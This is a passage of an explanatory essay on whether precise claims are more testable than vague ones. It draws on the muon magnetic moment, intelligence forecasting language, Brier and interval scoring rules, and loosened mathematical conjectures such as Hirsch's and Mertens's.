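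That test has given conflicting results. *BMW/DMZ calculation of the hadronic vacuum polarisation for the muon magnetic moment* (Stokes, Cotellucci and colleagues, 2026) describes a calculation with an error of 0.45% that removes the old conflict completely, and *Precision Muon Physics* (2026) still finds the 2025 prediction consistent with experiment. But Quanta Magazine's *Physicists Solve a Muon Mystery. Now, Old Results Don’t Add Up* (2026) reports that the new calculations disagree with other experiments. *New precise measurement of the e⁺e⁻ → π⁺π⁻(γ) cross section with BABAR* (2026) describes a new, blind analysis of more data from BABAR, one of the older experiments, in California. The preliminary results agree with those BABAR published in 2009. Hertzog and Hoferichter expect collision data to return to the prediction once physicists understand the discrepancies.

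The Standard Model has passed this test, but the test was weaker than Fermilab's precision would allow, because the theoretical error is about four times the experimental one. If an unknown particle added 100 units to the anomaly, the gap between prediction and measurement would be only about 1.6 standard errors, whereas it would be nearly five if the theory were as precise as the experiment.

### What precision does secure

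In each of these cases, precision showed that something was wrong and by how much, but not which assumption to give up. Le Verrier could calculate where to look for Neptune only because he knew the size and direction of the errors in Uranus's predicted positions. If the Standard Model had implied only that the muon's g is slightly more than 2, both the 2020 and the 2025 values would have agreed with it, and physicists would have had no reason to re-examine the collision data.

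The size of the gap between prediction and measurement also limits which explanations could save a theory. A planet too light to disturb Uranus noticeably would not have saved Newton's theory. Correcting the muon's electroweak contribution (from the weak nuclear force and the Higgs boson) could not have saved the Standard Model, because that contribution is only 154 units and the gap was 262.

Finally, changing a precise claim to save it from refutation leaves a record. Theorists listed every contribution to the muon's anomaly in 2020 and again in 2025, so anyone can compare the lists and see what changed. If they had instead kept the predicted value and widened its margin, they would have had to change ± 43 to about ± 130 in print, and explain why, to bring the gap below two standard errors. A psychologist with a vague theory can stretch it to cover new data without saying that its meaning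 has changed.

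## Does vague wording protect forecasters?

In March 1951, American intelligence officials wrote that an attack on Yugoslavia that year "should be considered a serious possibility". A few days later, the head of the State Department's planning staff asked one of them, Sherman Kent, what odds they had in mind. In *Words of Estimative Probability*, Kent recalls answering that his own estimate was about 65–35 in favour of an attack. This jolted the planner, who had understood the phrase to mean much lower odds. Kent then asked the other members of the board that had agreed on the wording. Their odds in favour of an attack ranged from 20–80 to 80–20.

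No attack came. The member who most doubted an attack had given that outcome a probability of 80%, and the member most confident of one had given it 20%, so the outcome favoured the doubter's estimate by four to one. But it did not count against the published sentence, which both had approved. *NIE 29/1* (1951), a follow-up estimate, repeated the phrase unchanged.

Replacing vague wording with a number does not make a forecast refutable by a single event, unless the number is 0% or 100%. A forecast of 65% leaves a 35% chance that the event won't happen. A bad result can still reduce the forecaster's credibility, or worsen their score if someone is scoring the forecasts.

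### Kent's chart and the poets

Kent and his colleague Max Foster tried to give the words fixed meanings. They first listed 11 phrases and attached odds to each, but the distinctions were finer than their evidence could support. They then started from the odds instead and kept five phrases.

| Phrase | Chance | Give or take about |
|---|---|---|
| almost certain | 93% | 6 points |
| probable | 75% | 12 points |
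| chances about even | 50% | 10 points |
| probably not | 30% | 10 points |
| almost certainly not | 7% | 5 points |

They reserved "possible" for important events that were neither certain nor impossible and whose odds nobody could estimate, and they banned adjectives in front of it. "Serious possibility" broke this rule, because "serious" suggests odds without specifying them.

Some of Kent's colleagues, whom he called the poets, objected that he was giving language a bogus precision. They wanted to keep phrases like "may well have", which Kent thought let a writer "say something without saying it". He wrote that analysts hate making difficult estimates, so they look for an expression that seems to have a definite meaning but frees them from responsibility. He admitted, though, that many readers were poets too and would miss the exact meaning of a carefully chosen word.

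The chart would have shown Kent's colleagues that they disagreed, but its phrases still stand for ranges, and none of them covers a chance of 15%. Dhami and Mandel point out in *Communicating uncertainty using words and numbers* that assigning numerical ranges to words does not remove their imprecision, and that probability words can help a speaker save face.

Vague wording did not protect the US Joint Chiefs of Staff when the Bay of Pigs invasion failed in 1961. Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018) recount in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* that the Joint Chiefs privately gave the plan, in which Cuban exiles would land and overthrow Fidel Castro, about a 30% chance of success. In writing, they told President Kennedy that it had "a fair chance of success". David Gray, who wrote their report, said they had expected people to read this as "not too good", but Kennedy thought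 it meant the odds were favourable. After the failure, Kennedy resented his advisers' lack of clarity, and in 1977 Gray was still troubled that he had not insisted on figures.

### Blame after a miss

In *When Unlikely Outcomes Occur*, Jenkins, Harris and Lark tested whether a word protects a forecaster better than a number. In their first experiment, 291 people read a volcanologist's forecast of whether lava would flow 3.5 kilometres from an erupting volcano. Some read that this was "unlikely", others that it had a "20% likelihood", and the rest read both, in either order. They rated how knowledgeable and trustworthy the volcanologist seemed, then learnt that the lava had gone further than 3.5 kilometres and rated the volcanologist again.

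The volcanologist lost credibility in every version, most after saying "unlikely" and least after saying "20% likelihood". Participants also judged "unlikely" the least correct of the four forecasts. Adding the number after the word did not help much. The volcanologist lost significantly more credibility after saying "unlikely (20% likelihood)" than after giving the number alone.

The second experiment, with 243 people, used a flood and a forest fire, and added a range of probabilities. Again "unlikely" did worst, while "10–30% likelihood" did no better or worse than "20% likelihood". In the third, 246 people saw the single figure, the same range or a narrower one, 15–25%, and the differences were not significant. Jenkins and colleagues had expected ranges to hold up better than single figures. They cite a 2010 experiment by Dieckmann and others in which, after a terrorist attack, people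 blamed the forecaster less if the forecast had been a range instead of a single percentage.

A range may protect a forecaster a little or not at all, and the word "unlikely" does harm, even though it covers 20% and many other chances. Jenkins and colleagues favour the explanation that "unlikely" draws attention to the event not happening, so when it happens, the forecaster seems to have said that it would not. This has little to do with how many chances the word covers. In related experiments, people saw a chart of past outcomes and had to complete a sentence such as "It is unlikely that the floodwater will extend __ km". They tended to choose a distance beyond any on the chart, as if "unlikely" meant "never".

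Other phrases for low chances, such as "there is a chance", draw attention to the event itself. Karl Halvor Teigen and Wibecke Brun found in 2003 that after an event had occurred, people were more surprised and rated the forecast as more wrong if it had used a phrase like "unlikely" rather than one like "there is a chance". Jenkins (2018) describes this as a mismatch between the direction of the phrase and the outcome. A forecaster who says that the river "could" flood will therefore look better if it does, while one who says that a flood is "unlikely" will look better if it doesn't. Neither word protects against both results, and the forecaster has to choose before knowing which will occur.

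The effect also depends on the probability. In an earlier study by the same group, *Maintaining Credibility When Communicating Uncertainty*, it made no difference whether a forecaster had said "likely" or "70%" when the event failed to occur. Both wordings direct attention to the event, so a miss damages both forecasters' credibility equally.

These experiments used imaginary disasters and one forecast each. Wording also had no reliable effect on what participants said they would do, such as evacuating a city or paying for insurance. A person who hears the same forecaster every week may come to judge the words by how often they turn out right. But for a single public miss, which is what most forecasters fear, the evidence suggests that a vague word would have been safer for Kent's analysts only if it had leaned towards what happened.

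Vague wording can also make forecasters seem more confident than they are. *Communicating Uncertainty*, in Issues in Science and Technology, gives the example of climate scientists, whose imprecise forecasts let people infer more confidence than the scientists intended. Experts may leave out numbers because they think a number would claim too much, but readers then supply their own.

### A sketch that fits everyone

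The psychologist Bertram Forer found a kind of imprecise statement that does protect its author. In *The Fallacy of Personal Validation* (1949), he describes giving 39 students a personality test and promising each a personal assessment. A week later, each student received a typed sketch with their name on it. The sketches were identical, and Forer had taken most of the 13 statements from a newsstand astrology book.

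The students rated from 0 to 5 how well the sketch revealed their character. Thirty-four of the 39 gave it a 4 or a 5, and Dickson and Kelly give the mean as 4.3 in *The Barnum Effect in Personality Assessment*. On average, students accepted 10.2 of the 13 statements as true. Only one student rated the test itself below 4. The student most critical of the sketch accepted five statements and still gave the test a 4.

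| Statement | True | False | Uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| "You have a tendency to be critical of yourself." | 38 | 0 | 1 |
| "At times you are extroverted…, while at other times you are introverted…" | 34 | 1 | 4 |
| "Your sexual adjustment has presented problems for you." | 18 | 9 | 12 |
| "Some of your aspirations tend to be pretty unrealistic." | 12 | 9 | 18 |

The students were mostly right to accept the statements, since nearly everyone is sometimes critical of themselves, just as nearly every man is over 1.5 metres tall. But they were wrong to treat the match as evidence for the test. A student would always agree with the statement about self-criticism if the test worked perfectly, and would still agree 38 times in 39 if it were worthless. Agreement therefore favours a perfect test over a worthless one by a factor of at most 1.03.

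Forer concluded that a test needs predictions that differ from one client to the next. He could have written a separate sketch for each student and asked them to pick their own out of ten. If the test were worthless, about one student in ten would pick correctly. The sketch he actually used included no statement of degree. People differ in how self-critical they are, for example, but it did not specify how self-critical the student was.

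Three weeks later, Forer asked the 32 students present to write down from memory how they had rated the sketch. Of the 16 who had given it the top mark, half remembered giving a lower one. By then they knew about the trick, so they had a reason to misremember.

Forer's statements were hard to refute because they were compatible with almost anything that could be true of a student. But people who heard that a flood was "unlikely" took the word to rule one out.

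### What rounding costs

Friedman and colleagues measured how much information forecasts lose when they are made less precise. They used 888,328 forecasts from the Good Judgment Project, which took part in a tournament sponsored by a US intelligence research agency between 2011 and 2015. For the project, 1,832 volunteers gave percentage probabilities for 380 yes-or-no questions, such as whether North Korea would detonate a nuclear bomb before a certain date.

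They graded the forecasts with the Brier score, which is the square of the difference between the forecast and what happened, counting an event as 1 if it happens and 0 if it does not. A forecaster who gives a 60% chance that a president will fall scores (1 − 0.6)² = 0.16 if he falls and (0 − 0.6)² = 0.36 if he stays. A lower score is better. The Brier score is a scoring rule, a formula for grading a forecast once the outcome is known, and it is designed so that honesty pays. If the true chance is p and the forecaster says q, the average score is

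p × (1 − q)² + (1 − p) × q² = p(1 − p) + (p − q)²

The first term on the right is the penalty that is unavoidable because the outcome is uncertain. The second is zero only if q equals p. Statisticians call such a rule strictly proper, because a forecaster who reports anything other than their real opinion gets a worse expected score.

The same formula shows how rounding affects the score. Suppose a forecaster correctly judges that an event has a 97% chance, but the only phrases available are "we judge that it will" and "we judge that it will not". A reader who knows only that the chance is above 50% does best to assume 75%. The average score then rises from 0.029 to 0.078, more than two and a half times as high. If the real chance is 60%, it rises only from 0.240 to 0.263. Vague language therefore raises the score proportionally more when the forecaster has good reason to be nearly certain.

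Friedman and colleagues rounded each forecast to the middle of the band it would fall in on a verbal scale. They tried scales with two bands (for verbs such as "we judge"), three (for low, moderate and high confidence) and seven, including the seven phrases that American intelligence analysts now officially use. The table shows the average percentage by which rounding worsened the Brier scores.

| Forecasters | Two bands | Three bands | Seven equal bands | Seven official phrases |
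|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, working alone | 15.0% | 5.9% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| All | 31.4% | 11.8% | 1.9% | 0.7% |
| Superforecasters | 562% | 236% | 40.4% | 6.1% |

The superforecasters were the top 2% of performers in each year. A few questions inflate their averages, but their median loss with two bands was still 142%, several times the loss for anyone else.

These figures show that the volunteers could tell a 60% chance from a 70% one well enough that rounding their forecasts made them less accurate. This counts against a common defence of vague language, that world politics is too complicated for anyone to make such distinctions. But the last column also supports Kent. A scale of seven phrases, if everyone knows what they mean, reduces accuracy by less than 1% for most forecasters. The larger losses come from rounding to two or three bands.

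Friedman and colleagues measured the accuracy lost to rounding, assuming a reader who decodes each phrase perfectly and takes the midpoint of its band. Misunderstanding a phrase adds to that loss. The planner who read "serious possibility" misunderstood it. If the real chance of an attack had been Kent's 65% and a reader took the phrase to mean 20%, the (p − q)² term would have been about 0.2, nearly doubling the average penalty.

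A slightly stronger defence of vagueness is that people are often overconfident, so blurring their forecasts might improve them. For the whole group, rounding the most extreme forecasts into seven equal bands improved the median score by 0.5%. Under a logarithmic scoring rule, which penalises confident mistakes much more heavily, the improvement was 7.5%. Because that rule gives an infinite penalty to someone who says 0% and is wrong, Friedman and colleagues first had to adjust the forecasts of 0% or 100%, which made up about 19% of the total. Rounding made superforecasters' extreme forecasts worse under both rules.

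The tournament could grade its forecasts because its organisers wrote questions that had clear answers and could mostly be settled within a few months. *Using Inferred Probabilities to Measure the Accuracy of Imprecise Forecasts* notes that published forecasts, by contrast, tend to be vague both about the event and about how certain it is, and proposes grading them by the probabilities that people infer from their wording. This works as long as people infer similar numbers. The grade for the Yugoslav estimate would depend mostly on whom we asked. After a year without an attack, its Brier score would be 0.04 if "serious possibility" meant 20% and 0.64 if it meant 80%.

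### Charging for width

A forecast of a quantity, such as a temperature or a price, often comes as a range with a stated confidence. If we only counted how often the outcome fell inside, "between 0 and 100" would always win. The interval score charges for width as well:

interval score = width + (2 ÷ α) × distance by which the outcome misses the interval

Here 1 − α is the stated confidence, and a lower score is better. For a 90% interval, α is 0.1, so each unit of width adds one point to the score, and each unit by which the outcome falls outside the interval adds 20.

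| Outcome | "20 to 30" | "0 to 100" |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 10 | 100 |
| 32 | 10 + 20 × 2 = 50 | 100 |
| 34.5 | 10 + 20 × 4.5 = 100 | 100 |
| 40 | 10 + 20 × 10 = 210 | 100 |

If the outcome is 32, the narrow interval misses it and the wide one contains it, but the narrow one still scores better. It would score worse only if it missed by more than 4.5. The penalty for missing depends on the forecaster's stated confidence. At 99%, each unit of a miss would add 200 points to the score, and the narrow interval would do worse at 32 (410 against 100, where lower is better).

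The factor 2/α makes it best to state an honest interval. Suppose a forecaster considers raising the top of a 90% interval by one unit. This adds one penalty point for width but saves 20 points if the outcome lies above the new top, so it is worth doing as long as the chance of that is more than one in 20. The same holds at the bottom, so the best interval leaves 5% of the probability above it and 5% below, which makes it a 90% interval.

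Suppose again that a tree looks 25 feet tall to an observer whose errors have a standard deviation of 5 feet. If the observer describes each of these ranges as a 90% interval, the average scores are:

| Claimed 90% interval | Average score |
|---|---|
| 22 to 28 feet | 40 |
| 17 to 33 feet (the honest one) | 21 |
| 0 to 50 feet | 50 |
| 1 inch to 100 yards | about 300 |

Here, a range that is too narrow hurts the score about as much as one that is far too wide. An observer who wants a good score therefore has no reason to claim more or less precision than they have.

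The score also gives a reason for preferring a narrow wrong estimate of the number of UN members to a wide right one, as some people did in Yaniv and Foster's experiments. The answer was 159. If both estimates had been 90% intervals, "140 to 150" would have scored 190, better than the 250 for "50 to 300". At 95% confidence the order reverses. Whether a near miss is better than a safe answer therefore depends on how sure the speaker claimed to be, and the estimates in that experiment came with no stated confidence.

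The formula needs a range with exact endpoints and a stated confidence, so it cannot grade "about 25 feet, probably". It penalizes wide ranges, but a forecaster can still avoid the penalty by using vague wording.

### Why "20% to 60%" is hard to grade

A forecaster with little evidence may not want to give a single probability, and may instead say that the chance of rain is "20% to 60%". Nobody will ever measure the chance of rain, so this range can't be checked the way the interval for the tree can. Tomorrow it will either rain or stay dry, and neither result would refute the range.

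Friedman and colleagues think such a range is equivalent to its midpoint. They argue that if the chance is equally likely to be anywhere from 20% to 60%, a decision maker should use 40%. Other theorists think a range means the forecaster has no single probability in mind, and they want a scoring rule that would reward such a forecaster for reporting the range.

Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane's *Forecasting with Imprecise Probabilities* (2011), expanded into a journal article in 2012, begins by applying the Brier score to whichever end of a forecast's range is closer to the truth. A forecast of "20% to 60%" for rain then scores 0.16 if it rains, because the top end misses by 0.4, and 0.04 if it does not. But "0% to 100%" scores zero either way, so the least informative forecast always gets the best possible score.

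The obvious fix is to add a penalty for width. With a penalty equal to the width, "25% to 75%" scores 0.0625 + 0.5 = 0.5625 whatever happens, while a flat 50% scores 0.25, so forecasters have no reason to give that range even if it is exactly what they think.

Seidenfeld and colleagues prove that no continuous rule that grades forecasts with a single number can be strictly proper for both ranges and exact probabilities. Under the Brier score, for example, a flat 50% gets a penalty of 0.25 whether or not it rains. Suppose a new rule also gives "20% to 60%" the same penalty in both cases. If that penalty is below 0.25, a forecaster who believes the chance is exactly 50% does better by reporting the range. If it is 0.25 or more, the range never does better than a flat 50%, so forecasters have no incentive to report it.

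- If the penalty is more than 0.25, the flat 50% is better whatever happens, so a forecaster who really has the range in mind should not report it.
- If it is less than 0.25, the range is better whatever happens, so a forecaster who is sure that the chance is exactly 50% should pretend to be unsure.
- If it is exactly 0.25, the two reports always get the same grade, and the rule gives no reason to prefer the honest one.

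If the rule penalizes the range differently for rain and for dry weather, the same argument works with some exact forecast other than 50%.

They avoid the problem by replacing the single grade with two scores, one that depends only on the lower end of the range and one that depends only on the upper end. They assume that the forecaster chooses the report with the best worst-case expected score. For someone whose range is 20% to 60%, the worst case for the lower-end score is that the chance is really 20%, so they do best to report 20%. The upper-end score similarly leads them to report 60%. But adding the two scores together brings the problem back, because a forecaster who knows nothing would get 2 for an honest "0% to 100%" and 1.5 for a flat 50%. The scores have to stay separate, with the second used only to break ties in the first. This is enough to make a forecaster report honestly, but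 it is a strange way to rank several forecasters, since the upper ends of their ranges would rarely affect the ranking.

Philosophers have drawn conclusions from this about belief. Some hold both that beliefs are rational because of their expected accuracy and that limited evidence calls for a range of probabilities. In 2017 Miriam Schoenfield argued that these views conflict. On plausible assumptions about how to measure accuracy, some exact probability will be at least as accurate as the range whatever happens, so someone who cares only about accuracy can never be required to adopt a range.

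In *Scoring imprecise credences*, Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler use a slightly more general version of the impossibility theorem to show a similar conflict in the work of the philosopher Jim Joyce, who had defended both views. Joyce would give up the idea that accuracy is always a single number. Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler would instead weaken the demand that rational people expect their own beliefs to be more accurate than any alternative, requiring only that they expect them to be at least as accurate. That allows the tie in the third case above, so a forecaster can rationally hold the range, but the score still does not reveal whether the forecaster holds it.

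More recent proposals take into account the person who will use the forecast. In *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts* (2025), decision makers first tell the forecaster how they will turn a range into a number, for example by averaging it or by planning for the worst case. If they always average, the forecaster gets the same score for "20% to 60%", "30% to 50%" or plain 40%. The proposal therefore picks the method at random and applies an ordinary proper scoring rule to the resulting number. If the decision maker might use the lower end, the upper end or the average, forecasters who shift either end away from what they believe will sometimes get a worse score.

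*Scoring Rules and Calibration for Imprecise Probabilities* (2024) also ties the grade to a particular decision, and it extends calibration to ranges. Exact forecasts are calibrated if, for example, it rains on about 30% of the days forecast at 30%. Over many days, a range can clearly fail such a check. If the forecaster says "20% to 60%" on 100 days and it rains on 90 of them, the range is almost certainly wrong, because even with an independent 60% chance of rain each day, this would happen less than once in a billion times. Forty wet days would fit the range and an exact forecast of 40% equally well. "0% to 100%" would fit any number of wet days.

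## Does loosening a mathematical conjecture protect it?

Many mathematical claims are easier to test than a forecast of a "20% to 60%" chance of rain, since even a hundred days of weather may not settle whether that forecast was good. "Every odd number above 1 is prime" is false because 9 = 3 × 3, and measurement error can't explain that counterexample away. So if mathematicians loosen a claim after it fails, we can see exactly what the loosening does.

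A conjecture is a claim that mathematicians suspect is true but have not proved. Warren Hirsch's conjecture about shapes and Franz Mertens's conjecture about whole numbers each set an exact limit on some quantity, and both turned out to be false. Looser versions of both stayed open until November 2026, when proofs found with AI settled them four days apart. The looser version of Mertens's conjecture was true, and that of Hirsch's was false.

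### Hirsch's limit

A polytope generalizes polygons and flat-sided solids without dents, such as cubes, to any number of dimensions. Its flat outer pieces are called facets, so a cube has six. Its diameter is the greatest distance between any two corners, counted as the fewest edges you can follow to get from one to the other. A cube's diameter is 3, the distance between opposite corners.

Hirsch conjectured in 1957 that a polytope with n facets in d dimensions has a diameter of at most n − d. For the cube, this bound is 6 − 3 = 3, which is its exact diameter. Hirsch was interested in the simplex method, which George Dantzig had devised in 1947 for problems such as finding the cheapest diet that meets a list of requirements. The method moves along the edges of a polytope from corner to corner until it reaches the best one, so it can need many steps if the corners are far apart.

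The conjecture failed twice, first in 1967, when Victor Klee and David Walkup found a counterexample among the unbounded regions that Dantzig's printed version also covered. Their example had four dimensions, eight facets and a diameter of 5. Ziegler (2012), in *Who Solved the Hirsch Conjecture?*, remarks that instead of declaring victory they went on to study the version for bounded shapes. After that, "the Hirsch conjecture" meant the bounded version. This narrowed the claim after a contrary result, but everyone could see the change, and nobody counted the 1967 example as support for the new version.

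*A counterexample to the Hirsch conjecture* (Santos 2010) refuted the bounded version with a single polytope. Santos started with a five-dimensional polytope that has 48 facets and two special corners six edges apart. This polytope satisfies the conjecture, which limits the diameter to the number of facets minus the dimension, here 43. He then repeatedly applied an operation that adds one dimension, one facet and at least one edge to the distance between the special corners. The limit stays at 43 while the distance grows until it exceeds the limit.

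| Operations | Dimensions (d) | Facets (n) | Hirsch's limit (n − d) | Distance between the special corners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 48 | 43 | 6 |
| 10 | 15 | 58 | 43 | at least 16 |
| 37 | 42 | 85 | 43 | at least 43 |
| 38 | 43 | 86 | 43 | at least 44 |

Nobody has written this polytope out in full, because it probably has about a trillion corners. Santos and two colleagues later found a smaller one, with 20 dimensions, 40 facets and a diameter of 21. In *A Formal Disproof of the Hirsch Conjecture*, Allamigeon, Canu and Strub (2023) used a proof assistant, a program that checks every step of a proof, to confirm a counterexample by Santos and his colleagues.

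### A limit that nobody states

Santos's polytope exceeded the limit by about 2%. Mathematicians could glue copies of such polytopes together to reach diameters about 5% above n − d, but no more. That 5% hardly matters to someone who wants to know whether the simplex method might take an absurdly long time. Ziegler wrote in 2012 that if Hirsch had wanted only some good limit on the worst case, "We honestly don't know" whether he was right.

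The looser version, already known as the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, holds that there is *some* polynomial f(n), perhaps n² or 1,000 × n⁵⁰, such that no polytope with n facets has a diameter above f(n). There was a good reason to ask for a polynomial. Computer scientists usually count an algorithm as efficient if a polynomial limits its number of steps, and a simplex method that walks along edges cannot be efficient in this sense unless the conjecture is true. In February 2026, *Circuit Diameter of Polyhedra is Strongly Polynomial* still called it the central open problem of the area.

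Neither Santos's polytope nor any finite list of polytopes can refute the polynomial version, because some polynomial is at least as large as every diameter on the list. If a critic finds a polytope with a diameter above n², that refutes the claim that the limit is n², but a defender can reply that the limit is n³.

This immunity comes from the order of "there is a limit" and "every polytope". The claim "There is a limit that every polytope obeys" requires one polynomial to work for all polytopes. Refuting it means showing that every polynomial fails, which takes infinitely many polytopes. A defender who moves to a higher limit after each counterexample is defending a different claim, "For every polytope there is a limit that it obeys", which is trivially true.

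OpenAI released a proof of that kind on 24 November 2026. The theorem, as given in Kalai (2026), *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News on Linear Programming*, is that for any constant C there are polytopes in d dimensions with 2d facets whose diameter is greater than d^C. Every polynomial in d eventually falls below some power of this kind, so no polynomial can bound the diameter. The mathematician Bill Gasarch made a related point about another of Paul Erdős's conjectures that AI refuted in 2026, on distances between points in a plane. In *Math, AI, and the Navier-Stokes Equations* (2026), he observes that the disproof had to supply infinitely many counterexamples, which is close to proving a universal statement.

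The smallest counterexample in the new proof has 10^(10^19) dimensions, according to an AI system's estimate that Huiberts reports in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*. Smaller ones may exist, but the proof does not settle whether any polytope that a computer could store has a diameter above n². Huiberts adds that real simplex programs do not stay exactly on the edges, so the practical effect is limited.

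The proof also refuted several claims weaker than Hirsch's but stronger than the polynomial one. Nicolai Hähnle had conjectured a limit of d × n, and Santos had asked whether the limit might be some constant times n (he suspected not). Either limit would imply the polynomial version, so both are false. A single member of the new family is enough to refute Hähnle's.

In 1992, Gil Kalai and Daniel Kleitman proved a still looser claim, that the diameter is never more than n^(log₂(d) + 1), which grows faster than any polynomial. For Santos's polytope, this bound is about 2.7 trillion, where Hirsch's limit was 43. Huiberts reports that before November, researchers disagreed about the polynomial version and most would not have bet either way. We now know that version is false, but researchers could not have learned this from its form.

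An unstated constant gives a conjecture less protection against a single counterexample that covers infinitely many cases. The 3-SAT problem is to decide whether n true-or-false variables can be set to satisfy a list of conditions, each involving three of the variables. Trying every assignment takes up to 2ⁿ attempts. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed the exponential-time hypothesis, that for some c above zero, every algorithm for 3-SAT takes at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case. Solving one instance quickly, or a thousand, could not refute this, since c might be tiny, but a single algorithm whose worst-case running time grew more slowly than 2^(cn) for every c above zero would.

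One algorithm could refute the hypothesis for every c, because an algorithm handles puzzles of every size. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) describes one that does, which OpenAI released in October and whose exponent grows more slowly than any fixed multiple of n. A stronger version of the hypothesis held roughly that, as the conditions get longer, no algorithm can do much better than trying everything. The stronger version implies the weaker one, so the same algorithm refuted both, and retreating to the weaker one would not have avoided refutation.

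### Mertens's limit and the Riemann hypothesis

The other pair uses a score for each whole number. A number scores 0 if it is divisible by a square larger than 1, as 12 is by 4. Otherwise it scores 1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number. The scores from 1 to 12 are 1, −1, −1, 0, −1, 1, −1, 0, 0, 1, −1 and 0. M(x) is the sum of the scores up to x, so M(12) is −2.

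Thomas Stieltjes in 1885, and Mertens in 1897, conjectured that the size of this total is always less than the square root of x:

|M(x)| < √x for every x above 1

The square root of 12 is about 3.5, so the conjecture holds there. It holds for every number anyone has checked, up to at least 10¹⁶. A single number that broke the limit would refute it.

But the conjecture is false. In *Disproof of the Mertens Conjecture* (1985), Odlyzko and te Riele proved that M(x) exceeds 1.06 × √x for infinitely many x. M(x) ÷ √x behaves like a sum of waves, one for each zero of the Riemann zeta function. The waves have unrelated frequencies, so their peaks rarely coincide. They computed many zeros precisely, then used a computer to find a place where enough peaks nearly line up to push the sum above 1. Their proof shows that a counterexample exists but does not identify one. SciPython's *The Mobius function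 and the Mertens conjecture* cites a 2006 result by Tadej Kotnik and te Riele showing that the first one is below 10^(6.91 × 10³⁹).

Before the disproof, the conjecture had held in all of the billions of cases checked. A comparison with coin tosses suggests why this was poor evidence. If the scores were random tosses of +1 and −1, the total after x tosses would typically be around √x in size. It would exceed √x again and again, and the largest multiple of √x reached so far would keep growing, but extremely slowly. According to *The Mertens conjecture* (te Riele, 2015), Albert Ingham had already raised serious doubts in 1942, on other grounds.

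If the conjecture had been true, the Riemann hypothesis would have followed from it. The Riemann hypothesis concerns where Riemann's function is zero, and mathematicians value it because those zeros control how evenly the prime numbers are spread. Refuting Mertens did not refute Riemann, because a false claim can have true consequences. The consequence in this case is a looser limit on M(x). As *Mertens function* notes, the Riemann hypothesis is equivalent to

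M(x) = O(x^(1/2 + ε)) for every ε > 0

The O stands for a bound with an unspecified constant. The claim is that for every ε > 0 there is a constant C such that |M(x)| ≤ C × x^(1/2 + ε) for all x ≥ 1. If ε is 0.01 and x is 10¹⁰⁰, the extra factor x^ε is 10, so the bound is 10C√x.

C is unspecified, so no single value of M(x) contradicts the claim. If a computer found that M(x) was 500 × √x somewhere, a defender could set C to 500 or more. An intermediate claim is that |M(x)| is at most some constant times √x. Stieltjes believed he had proved it but never published a proof, and mathematicians have long expected it to be false. Odlyzko and te Riele's result does not refute it, because the constant might be 2.

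On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis made with the company's model Claude. The looser limit on M(x) is therefore true, so loosening did save this claim. The looser claim was still very hard to prove. The Riemann hypothesis was one of the most famous open problems in mathematics, and for well over a century nobody could prove even this version, which leaves the constant unspecified.

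### One number that would have refuted Riemann

The limit with the missing constant looks as safe from counterexamples as the polynomial Hirsch conjecture. But in 1984 Guy Robin proved that the Riemann hypothesis is true if, and only if,

σ(n) < e^γ × n × ln(ln n) for every n above 5040

Here σ(n) is the sum of the divisors of n, ln is the natural logarithm and e^γ is about 1.781. For n = 5040, the divisors add up to 19,344 and the right-hand side is about 19,240, so the inequality fails. For n = 10,080, the divisors add up to 39,312 and the right-hand side is about 39,880, so it holds.

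This formula is fully specified. If anyone found a number above 5040 that broke it, the Riemann hypothesis would be false, and anyone able to factorise the number could check. A single nontrivial zero off the critical line would also refute Riemann's own version. Computers have examined trillions of zeros without finding one off the line.

| Claim | What could refute it | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| A polytope's diameter is at most n − d | one polytope | refuted in 2010 |
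| Some polynomial limits the diameter | infinitely many polytopes | refuted in 2026 |
| M(x) stays within √x of zero | one number | refuted in 1985 |
| M(x) = O(x^(1/2 + ε)) for every ε > 0 | infinitely many numbers | proved in 2026 |
| Robin's inequality holds above 5040 | one number | proved in 2026 |

The last two claims in the table are equivalent, but before Robin proved this, a single number could have refuted one and apparently not the other. A number that violated Robin's inequality would have refuted both, but a critic would have needed Robin's theorem to see that. The theorem is like an auxiliary hypothesis in physics, except that mathematicians have proved it, so a defender cannot reject it to save the claim. A claim can therefore look immune to counterexamples only because of its wording. A critic who finds no potential falsifier in one wording should look for an equivalent wording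 before concluding that none exists.

A single polytope could refute Hähnle's conjectured limit of d × n, but that limit is stronger than the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, so such a counterexample would not have refuted the polynomial conjecture. Before November, nobody had a version equivalent to the polynomial conjecture that one polytope could refute.

Missing constants can also make a *proved* theorem hard to use. Sendov's conjecture is about polynomials of degree n. Gasarch recounts that mathematicians had proved it for every n up to 8, and that Terence Tao had proved it for every sufficiently large n, but nobody knew how large n had to be. Tao's theorem therefore did not settle the conjecture for degree 9, or even for degree one billion. By August 2026 there was a proof for all degrees, and Tao had written an explanation of it.

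### What counts as a polyhedron?

These claims all have exact meanings. Unstated constants make them unspecific, but "polytope" and "prime factor" have no borderline cases. Mathematical words did not all begin that way. In *Proofs and Refutations*, which first appeared as articles in 1963 and 1964, Imre Lakatos (the philosopher of research programmes) imagines a class arguing about a formula of Leonhard Euler's. For any polyhedron, or flat-sided solid, with V corners, E edges and F faces,

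V − E + F = 2

A cube has 8 corners, 12 edges and 6 faces, which gives 2. The teacher offers a proof that goes back to Augustin-Louis Cauchy:

1. Remove one face and stretch the rest flat, as if it were made of rubber. V − E + F should now be 1, because one face has gone.
2. Draw diagonals until every face is a triangle. Each diagonal adds one edge and one face, so the total stays the same.
3. Remove the triangles one at a time from the outside. Each removal takes away either an edge and a face, or two edges, a corner and a face, so the total still stays the same. At the end there is one triangle, and 3 − 3 + 1 = 1.

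The students then produce shapes that do not fit.

| Shape | V | E | F | V − E + F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cube | 8 | 12 | 6 | 2 |
| Cube with a cube-shaped hollow inside | 16 | 24 | 12 | 4 |
| Picture frame | 16 | 32 | 16 | 0 |
| Cube with a smaller cube standing on one face | 16 | 24 | 11 | 3 |

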